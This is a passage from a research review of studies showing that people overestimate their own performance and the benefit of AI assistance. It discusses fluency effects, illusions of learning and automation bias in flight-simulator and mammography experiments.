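In the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. Of the 452 people in the analysis, 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |
| Difference | 3.60 | 3.51 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

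People who worked without AI overestimated their scores as much as people who used ChatGPT, and were just as bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The lead researchers' university, Aalto, announced the study under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which is therefore misleading. The difference between the two groups' estimates almost exactly matched the difference between their scores, so anyone who had used the estimates to work out the benefit of ChatGPT would have got it right. The match may be partly luck, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

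The error would still matter to a reviewer deciding whether the answers were good enough to send out. Participants with ChatGPT believed about three of their 20 answers were wrong, but nearly seven were.

In the second experiment, the researchers also promised extra money to participants whose estimates came close to their real scores. People with ChatGPT still overestimated by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 in the first experiment, which offered no bonus. This isn't a strong test of incentives, because the bonus was only 50 pence and everyone in the second experiment was offered it. But it does suggest that people weren't wrong merely because they didn't bother to think about their estimates.

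Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. In both experiments, those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their test scores by more. Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is too strong. The correlations were about 0.2, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the error. The literacy scores were also self-assessments, and someone who overrates their logical ability may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that AI training will automatically make people better judges of their work.

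### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves the most, while people who do well slightly underestimate themselves. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 research, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so people who lack those skills can't see their own mistakes.

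Others think the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose that everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile. People in the bottom quarter are at about the 12th percentile on average, so they overestimate by 53 points. People in the top quarter are at about the 88th, so they underestimate by 23. This looks just like the Dunning-Kruger effect, although the weakest people have no less insight than the strongest. Luck adds to the pattern, since some people with very low scores had a bad day and gave an estimate that fits their usual performance. Fernandes and colleagues point out that large studies have found the effect again, in both logical and verbal reasoning. But an artefact would also reappear in large studies, so replication alone can't rule one out.

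They tried to get around the problem with a model of skill and self-estimates. Each person has a skill θ, and her chance of solving a problem is Φ(θ), where Φ is the function that converts a score on a bell curve into a probability. The chance she believes she has is

Φ((θ + c) / σ)

Here c is a bias that everyone in the group shares, and σ measures how much noise in people's self-knowledge pulls their estimates together. Weak and strong solvers overrate their skill by the same amount if σ is 1, but strong solvers overrate theirs less than weak solvers do if σ is above 1. With c at 0.6, for example, a weak solver who gets 6 problems out of 20 right would estimate about 11 whether σ was 1 or 1.5. A strong solver who gets 14 right would estimate 17 if σ was 1, but only 15 if it was 1.5. The researchers count a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if c is above zero and σ is above 1.

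For people without AI, σ was 1.78 in the earlier sample and 1.53 in the second experiment. For people with ChatGPT it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1, so by this definition the effect disappeared with AI. In the raw scores from the first experiment, however, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by about 4.5 points and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. In the model, this pattern comes from the shared bias and the scale's upper limit, because someone who got 16 right can't overestimate by more than 4.

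The effect probably flattened because ChatGPT made people's scores similar. More than half the participants in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. If most people submit answers from the same system, their own skill makes little difference to their scores. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and left them equally unaware. Even the top scorers overestimated themselves, which top scorers don't usually do, so the effect didn't flatten because weak performers learned to judge themselves better.

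*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested 249 people on logical reasoning and found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice. People who are sure they can solve a problem alone have less reason to use the AI's help.

### Credit for help that never came

Experiments with fake AI systems show how much help people perceive only because they expect it. In the word-puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues, described earlier, 75 participants remained after exclusions. Before starting, they expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 21.1 without it. They actually solved 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. Their forecast for the AI condition was almost exact, but they wrongly expected the nonexistent system to help them solve about three more puzzles. People can therefore estimate their score with AI accurately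 and still misjudge how much the AI helps. In the law-school experiment, by contrast, participants misjudged both scores but correctly estimated the difference between them.

Working through the puzzles did not correct this. Participants lowered their ratings afterwards, but about equally for both conditions.

In Kosch and colleagues' other experiment, people who were told that the puzzles would get easier or harder depending on their mistakes rated their performance higher than a group with no supposed help. People who were told that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam gave themselves no higher ratings than that group, so a sham AI doesn't always make people think they did better.

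Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether a negative description of an AI would stop people from overestimating how much it helped them. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and half of them read beforehand that the AI had made earlier users perform worse. Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They actually scored about 180 (90%) in both conditions. They greatly underestimated their own scores but still credited the AI with 12 or 13 extra correct answers, when the real difference was one or two. The negative description made no clear difference to these estimates.

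However, only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI. Careful reading also seems to weaken the illusion. In an online follow-up, people who could skim the negative description expected 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it, while those who had to prove they had understood it expected about 3 more, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, report that expecting a technology to enhance their abilities made people take more risks. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* describes the experiment, in which 27 people played a card game with a supposed AI-controlled brain interface that used sounds to help them track the losing cards. The game was rigged so that losing cards hardly ever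 came up, which gave players little chance to discover that the interface did nothing.

All these systems supposedly worked in the background, where nobody could inspect what they did. People can read a chatbot's answer, so their expectations may have less influence on how they judge it.

Real assistance can also mislead people about whether their work has improved. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks in which security mattered. Those with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This is a worse error than the one with the logic problems, because people were wrong about the direction of the effect. Another study from the same period, *Lost at C*, found little effect on security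 when 58 students wrote a small program in C. Codex is long out of date, so neither result is much evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is now. Perry's study is still a useful example because security flaws don't stop a program from running, so a programmer who only checks that it runs will miss them.

### When people underestimate themselves

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the study, 704 people practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, while the other four had a chatbot that gave hints and provided full answers only on request. Before the test, everyone predicted how many questions they would get right.

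All five groups, including those who had practised with AI, underestimated themselves, by between 0.53 and 0.93 questions on average. Those who had practised alone predicted about 3.0 and got 3.9. Those who had used the plain chatbot predicted slightly more, about 3.2, and got slightly less, 3.7, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant.

This result is compatible with the law-school study because the two studies asked people to judge different things. Fernandes and colleagues asked about finished work, most of which ChatGPT had done, while Maier and colleagues asked people to predict what they could do without help. Maier's participants also saw the correct solution after each of ten practice problems, so they could check how good they were, which the law-school participants could not do.

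The experiment was also a weak test of how AI affects self-knowledge. Nearly a third of people with the plain chatbot never used it, and only 39% ever asked it for a full answer. Access to the chatbot didn't significantly lower their test scores, so they had no large loss of skill to overlook.

Maier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could stop people from handing too much of the work to a chatbot. After each practice problem, two of the groups read a short AI-written note about how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. A note might say that the chatbot had done the working, so the participant had practised reading a solution instead of producing one. Each note ended with something to notice on the next problem, but did not tell people to ask the chatbot for less help.

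People who got these notes requested full answers on 5 percentage points fewer of the problems and scored 5 points higher on the test, although the interval for the difference in test scores just includes zero. The notes seem to have worked mostly by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with the notes and 70% of the time without them. Another intervention gave people fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, but it did not significantly improve either outcome.

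The notes that Maier and colleagues call "metacognitive feedback" did not measurably improve metacognition. People who received them predicted their test scores no more accurately, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. It seems that people can learn to use AI more sensibly without getting better at judging their own performance.

### Koch's decoupling proposal

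Koch has proposed a general explanation for these findings, called "metacognitive decoupling". Normally, what people produce, what they understand, how good they think they are, and how well calibrated they are go together. Koch argues that with AI, output improves much more than understanding does. People then judge themselves by the output, partly because long, fluent explanations make them more confident, and their calibration gets worse or at least does not improve.

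The separation between output and understanding is well supported. The students in Bastani's experiment are a clear example. They did better with an AI tutor and worse once it was gone, and Maier and colleagues add that the students did not recognise the decline, so they fit the whole proposal.

The claim about calibration is weaker. Koch writes that the gap between actual and estimated performance widens with AI. The first law-school experiment suggests this, since the estimated bias of ChatGPT users was about twice that of the earlier sample, but in the second experiment people without AI overestimated just as much. The proposal is hard to test because it also allows calibration to stay the same, so even this result doesn't refute it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the gap between belief and performance grew over three rounds of problem-solving,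 especially on complex problems, as participants used AI more. However, the increase in AI use didn't necessarily cause the gap to grow.

A better test would combine the two designs. People would practise with an AI that gives full answers by default, as Bastani's students did, and then predict their unaided scores, as Maier's participants did. If Koch is right, they should overestimate those scores, and by more than people who practised alone.

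### When the AI is almost always right

GPT-4o got about a third of the law-school problems wrong, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Suppose a newer model solves 19 of the 20, and people keep submitting its answers and believing they got 17 right. They would underestimate their scores by two points, whereas the original participants overestimated theirs by about four. If the model solved exactly 17, their estimates would be correct on average, even though they were no better at judging their work.

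They may still be unable to find the one wrong answer. If their AUC is still 0.62, they will be less confident of about seven of the right answers than of the wrong one. When they recheck their work, starting with the answer they are least sure of, they will go through those seven before they reach the mistake, compared with nine or ten if they checked in random order.

The AUC might change with a stronger model. The model's remaining mistakes could be harder to notice, or they could occur on problems so difficult that people know to be suspicious. But higher accuracy doesn't seem to raise the AUC by itself. In the second law-school experiment, people with ChatGPT got 67% of their answers right and people without it got 49%, but their AUCs were almost identical.

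A more accurate model still helps people who never check its answers, because they accept fewer wrong ones. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones matters more when mistakes do more harm and when people accept more answers. If a model is 95% accurate, a reviewer who approves 200 of its answers a week without catching any errors lets about ten wrong ones through, though she may correctly believe that nearly all of her approvals were sound.

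Discrimination also becomes harder to measure as accuracy rises, because measuring it requires wrong answers. Maier and colleagues had to leave 303 of their 704 participants out of the AUC analysis because those participants got all six test questions right or all six wrong. A company that tested its reviewers with a very accurate model could have almost no data on whether they can spot the model's mistakes, even if their estimates were excellent on average.

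## Why fluent answers seem correct and understood

People in the law-school experiment were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, perhaps because ChatGPT explained both equally smoothly. Decades of experiments suggest that people treat ease of reading, or processing fluency, as a sign that a statement is true, that they understand it, or that they have learned something.

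### How ease becomes evidence

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists what people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is consistent and plausible, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it, and whether the source is credible. Checking all of this takes work, but readers notice immediately how easy a text is to read. Familiar, coherent claims tend to be easier to read than strange, muddled ones, so ease of reading is often a reasonable shortcut for judging a claim.

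The shortcut fails because people are bad at telling why a statement is easy to read. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which repetition, rhyme and clearer lettering made statements seem truer. For example, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Rhyme and lettering make a sentence easier to read but have nothing to do with whether it is true.

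Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue and gets a clear paragraph about how air scatters light. She may conclude that the paragraph is correct, that she will remember it next week, or that she could explain it to a friend without looking. Any of these beliefs can be wrong while the others are right. For example, she might memorise a false explanation, or read a true one and soon forget it. A reviewer mostly needs to know whether the text is true, while a student rating an AI tutor needs to know whether she has learned anything. Someone who will have to catch the AI's next mistake needs to understand the subject herself.

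### Seeming true

Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" from definitely false to definitely true. In a later session, people rated 40 statements, half of them repeated from the first, and thought the repeated ones more likely to be true. However, some people may have remembered hearing a statement before and taken that as confirmation, rather than believing it because it was easier to process.

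In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by showing each statement only once. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. Some statements appeared on a white background in red or blue, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

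The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition in Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies, so a nice typeface alone won't convince many people. AI-written text can be easy to read for several reasons at once, such as familiar phrasing, orderly structure and plain wording, but these experiments didn't measure their combined effect.

Fluency also seems to have more influence when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which easy statements seemed especially true after a run of harder ones. People may therefore be less impressed by polished AI prose once everything they read is polished, though that is speculation.

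### Feeling that one has learned

Carpenter and colleagues showed students a video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly and haltingly. Students who watched the halting version expected to remember less but remembered just as much. Later results are mostly similar. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, and Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures biased students' ratings of their instructor as well as their sense of how much they had learned. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, reported that fluency can affect learning too. If fluent lecturers teach somewhat better, students who feel they have learned more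 from them are partly right.

In those experiments, students overrated a fluent lecture that was no worse than the alternative. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) showed that students can prefer teaching from which they learn less. The experiment involved 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In one kind of class, the instructor solved sample problems on slides while students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. Each student had one class of each kind, on different topics, with identical handouts. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

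Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A university that picked the method students said taught them more would have picked the worse one. This kind of reversal can corrupt AI training on human ratings.

Deslauriers and colleagues think fluency partly explains why students misjudged how much they learned. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the active class, students were painfully aware of what they could not do. They apparently took their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning, although it was helping them learn.

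Their statistical evidence for this explanation is less convincing. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" also felt that they had learned more, and the researchers treat agreement with that statement as a measure of fluency. In further interviews, students said they took the statement to be mainly about clarity, organisation and flow. But students who feel they have learned a lot may well call the teacher effective for that reason, so the feeling of learning could be causing the high ratings.

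Students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging how much they had learned. This suggests that people rely on how easy something feels mainly when they have no better way to judge, which is also when they are most likely to ask an AI for help.

### Feeling able to explain

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they try to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than they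 overestimated their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

These participants had no smooth explanation to read, so presentation can't have caused the illusion. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Because zippers are easy to use, people may think they understand how they work. A supervisor who works with an AI every day could make the same mistake about the AI or the code it writes.

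Having people explain things may not reduce overconfidence in the way Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which explaining one thing made people less sure that they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people humbler in general without showing them what they have misunderstood. If so, requiring reviewers to explain an AI's answers before approving them would reduce their average overconfidence, but might not help them identify the answers they had failed to understand.

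Searching the internet has the opposite effect. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments in which half the participants looked up answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, while the other half read the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the result in four experiments.

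Fisher writes that people's ratings rose even when their search turned up nothing useful. Fluent answers can't explain that rise, because the searches returned no answers. People seem to count information within easy reach as something they already know. A chatbot that answers almost any question immediately might encourage this even more than a search engine. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts, but does not show, that such illusions will grow as access to information becomes more seamless.

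People can also overestimate how well they understand the AI itself. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues of software that explains an AI's decisions to its users. People who read the explanations felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Anyone supervising an AI needs to make such predictions to anticipate where it will go wrong.

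### Longer answers from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the form of an AI's answer changes how much people believe it. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

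In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. Their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, close to the 0.62 in the law-school study. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers separated them better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the participants.

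The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Participants were more confident with short explanations than with none, and most confident with long ones. The answer was the same in all three versions, so a longer explanation did not make it more likely to be right. Longer explanations also did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference.

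This is direct evidence that people's error in judging AI varies with the length of its output. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because a hundred words take more effort to read than nine, so participants can't have been responding only to ease of reading. They may have been impressed that the model gave reasons at all. Most knew little about the subjects and weren't supposed to look anything up, so they had no good way to check the reasons.

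Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then used the ratings they had already collected to simulate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. In the simulation, people's estimates became more accurate on average, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This depends on the model's internal confidence being a fair guide to when it might be wrong, but it suggests that part of the problem lies in how models write.

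### What students believe they learned from AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a plain chatbot improved students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had the plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and some had a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes, and told it to give hints instead of answers.

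| | Practice score (of 100) | Exam score (of 100) | How students thought AI had affected their exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 | |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 | Not for the worse |
| Tutor giving hints | 65 | 32 | For the better |

The scores in the two chatbot rows are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot. Both groups of students were too optimistic. Those with the plain chatbot didn't notice a loss of about five points, and those with the tutor wrongly believed they had gained.

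Even so, the students' impressions seem to have put the two chatbots in the right order. A school choosing between the chatbots based on these impressions would probably have picked the tutor, the better choice. But a school deciding whether to allow the plain chatbot at all would have had no warning from them. No student tried both chatbots, so we don't know what students would have said if they had compared the two directly.

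Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the plain chatbot to avoid the work. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so the researchers also checked whether it had taught students wrong methods. They matched each exam problem with the similar practice problem. When the chatbot made more logical errors on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem, but their loss on the matching exam problem was hardly any bigger.

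Bastani and colleagues did not vary how fluent the chatbots were, so we can't be sure why the students misjudged their learning. The chatbot's explanations may have been so clear that students thought they could have produced them. Students may also have judged by their practice scores, which had improved. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* cites earlier research by Bjork and Bjork on a related mistake, in which students confuse how easily something comes to mind now with how well they have stored it. The paper also argues that features that make students rate AI tutors highly, such as immediate answers and smooth conversation, may undermine learning. The Harvard experiment supports this by analogy, but the Turkish one only partly does, because students seem to have thought more highly of the tutor that withheld answers.

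*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared three ways of using AI that were meant to make people think: writing explanations for their future selves, answering contrastive quizzes, and working from guided hints. A baseline group used none of these. On the first task, the baseline group rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but earned the lowest grades in the study, averaging 1.90 on a three-point scale. The group that rated its understanding lowest, at 4.32, scored 2.36. The ratings were all high and close together, so they would have been little help in deciding which method worked.

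This error is hard to measure partly because a feeling of learning rated on a five-point scale can't be subtracted from a test score. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a better method. After a test, students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other condition (without AI if they had used it, with AI if they hadn't). The difference between the two estimates is the student's own estimate of b, in the same units as the measured effect.

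Few studies are this careful. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 concerned AI, and those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Self-reports are a poor way to study how AI affects thinking if people can't recognize those effects in themselves.

### When ease is a good guide

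Reber and Unkelbach defend fluency as a cue. They argue that if most of the statements people come across are true, the ones that feel familiar will usually be true as well. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which can be applied to well-written answers too:

P(right | fluent) = P(fluent | right) × P(right) / P(fluent)

Suppose that 60% of the answers people write on some subject are right. People who know the subject tend to write more clearly, so suppose also that 80% of the right answers are fluent, but only 40% of the wrong ones. A fluent answer then has a 75% chance of being right and a clumsy one 33%, so it is sensible for a reader to trust fluent writing.

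Now suppose that a language model is also right 60% of the time, but writes 95% of its answers fluently whether they are right or wrong. A fluent answer then has a 60% chance of being right, so fluency no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If she keeps her old habit, she will be 75% sure of a fluent answer, which is 15 points too confident. These numbers are invented, and the fluency of real AI text is a little more informative, since Steyvers' participants did slightly better than chance.

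People can unlearn the habit of believing statements because they are easy to read, at least in a laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Unkelbach (2007) first showed people statements they already knew to be true or false. For one group, all the easily readable statements were false. When these people then judged unfamiliar statements, they were more inclined to believe the ones that were hard to read. They needed clear feedback to learn this, and they had it because they knew whether each practice statement was true. Someone who asks a chatbot questions she can't answer herself won't often get such feedback.

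Raising the stakes may help less. In the Turkish experiment, students misjudged the effect of the chatbots even though both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The Harvard tests didn't count, so students there may have had little reason to think hard about how much they had learned.

Another idea is to make text harder to read so that people think more carefully. A well-known experiment found that people solved more trick maths problems when the problems were printed in a hard-to-read font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. This suggests that printing AI output in a hard-to-read font won't make reviewers more careful, though it doesn't undermine the separate finding that easy-to-read text seems truer. Improve with Metacognition's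 *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* questions whether contrived differences in legibility matter much for real studying, and recommends research on realistic differences such as how clearly a lecturer speaks.

In the law-school study, people who used ChatGPT did not overestimate their scores by more than those who worked alone. This is stronger evidence against the idea that fluent AI answers explain most overconfidence, because if ChatGPT's smooth explanations had misled people about their scores, its users should have overestimated by more. Their higher scores left them less room to overestimate, but the result still suggests that people would have had much of their overconfidence about AI-assisted work even without AI.

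### Does fluency explain the errors about time?

Some evidence suggests that people mistake ease for speed. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study in which Song and Schwarz gave people identical instructions for an exercise, in either a plain font or one that looked like brushwork. Those given the plain font expected the exercise to take less time. The developers in METR's study, some of whom found that working with AI took less effort, may have made a similar mistake.

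However, fluency can't be the whole explanation. The outside experts in METR's trial and the forecasters in the chatbot study by Yu and colleagues overestimated the time savings even though they hadn't just worked with the AI. The freelancers in the early Copilot trial underestimated how much time they had saved, although a tool that writes code as people type must have felt easy to use.

Fluency therefore explains errors about quality and learning better than it explains errors about time. An experiment could measure how much fluency contributes to the time errors by giving people two versions of an AI tool, one smooth and one awkward, that take equally long to use, and asking how many minutes each saved them.

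## Automation bias and the errors a reviewer never sees

People accept an AI's mistakes for reasons other than fluent writing. In the 1990s, psychologists found that students in a flight simulator would follow wrong instructions from a simple monitoring program, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate. The program displayed only short messages, so fluent writing can't explain why the students followed it.

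Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. Mostafavi made both when he filed quotations that ChatGPT had invented and didn't look for fabrications that his other three chatbots hadn't flagged.

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong advice, because she has to look for what the AI left out without any hint that something is missing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when instructed to do a narrow task, leave out hazards they would otherwise report. For example, a model asked to measure a kidney stone might measure it correctly but not mention a tumour next to it. The paper predicts that a doctor who trusts such a model won't find the missing hazard on her own.

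### Over-relying and overestimating

Complacency means checking a system less than one should. It doesn't always lead to an error, since a pilot who stops watching a gauge misses no problem if the reading stays normal. Overtrust is a belief that the system is more reliable than it is. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias both come from where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices. Most early research put people under pressure from several tasks at once. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the system's output is hard to check.

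Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone was biased. A driver in a strange city who follows her satnav down a closed road has made a mistake, but following it was reasonable if it is right 99 times out of 100 and she would have to stop the car to check each turn. To show automation bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone, or what she could easily have checked. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues, that counts only cases where someone first answered correctly and then changed the answer after seeing the system's wrong one. Other studies use looser measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes the residents would have made anyway.

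Automation bias also differs from overestimating the benefit of assistance. Suppose an AI raises the share of scans a radiologist reads correctly from 80% to 88%, and she correctly estimates that it adds eight percentage points. She is still over-relying on the AI if she accepts wrong ratings that a second look would have exposed, and by catching them she might have reached 92%.

People can also overestimate how much AI helps them even when they rarely defer to it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions but still thought it was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

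### The flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research she ran with Mosier and others, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

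The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. An airline that looked only at total scores would have been right to install the aid, but would have had no reason to suspect that its pilots had stopped noticing certain events.

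Students obeyed the aid even though they underrated it, so overtrust doesn't explain this result, at least not in any simple way. The aid announced 94% of events, but students thought it announced only about 81%. They also thought it gave wrong instructions more often than it did.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate made more omissions (a correlation of 0.44) and more errors of commission (about 0.6). So did students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid. If NASA had asked which students the aid helped most, those who followed the most wrong instructions would have tended to name themselves. They could still have been right, because following the aid closely may also have helped them more on the many events where it was correct.

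Skitka and her colleagues then tested remedies in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference to either kind of error, and telling students that they must check each instruction didn't clearly help. None of these measures reduced omissions. A student who distrusts the instructions can check each one as it arrives, but nothing prompts her to look for an event that the aid fails to announce.

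The participants were students playing a simple game for course credit, and the aid was far cruder than a language model. Later medical studies provide better evidence, from people doing tasks much closer to their own jobs.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists would accept wrong ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The system was fake, so the researchers could choose its mistakes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The supposed AI rated the first ten correctly, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 incorrectly.

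| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the two rates to 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Copying the AI every time would have scored 70%. On these figures, the less experienced radiologists did worse than the sham system, and the very experienced ones did about the same. They followed much of its bad advice and rejected about a fifth of its good advice.

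Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many of these they would have misread without a suggestion. The researchers also set the AI's error rate at 30% for the test, so the overall figures are a poor guide to what happens in a real clinic.

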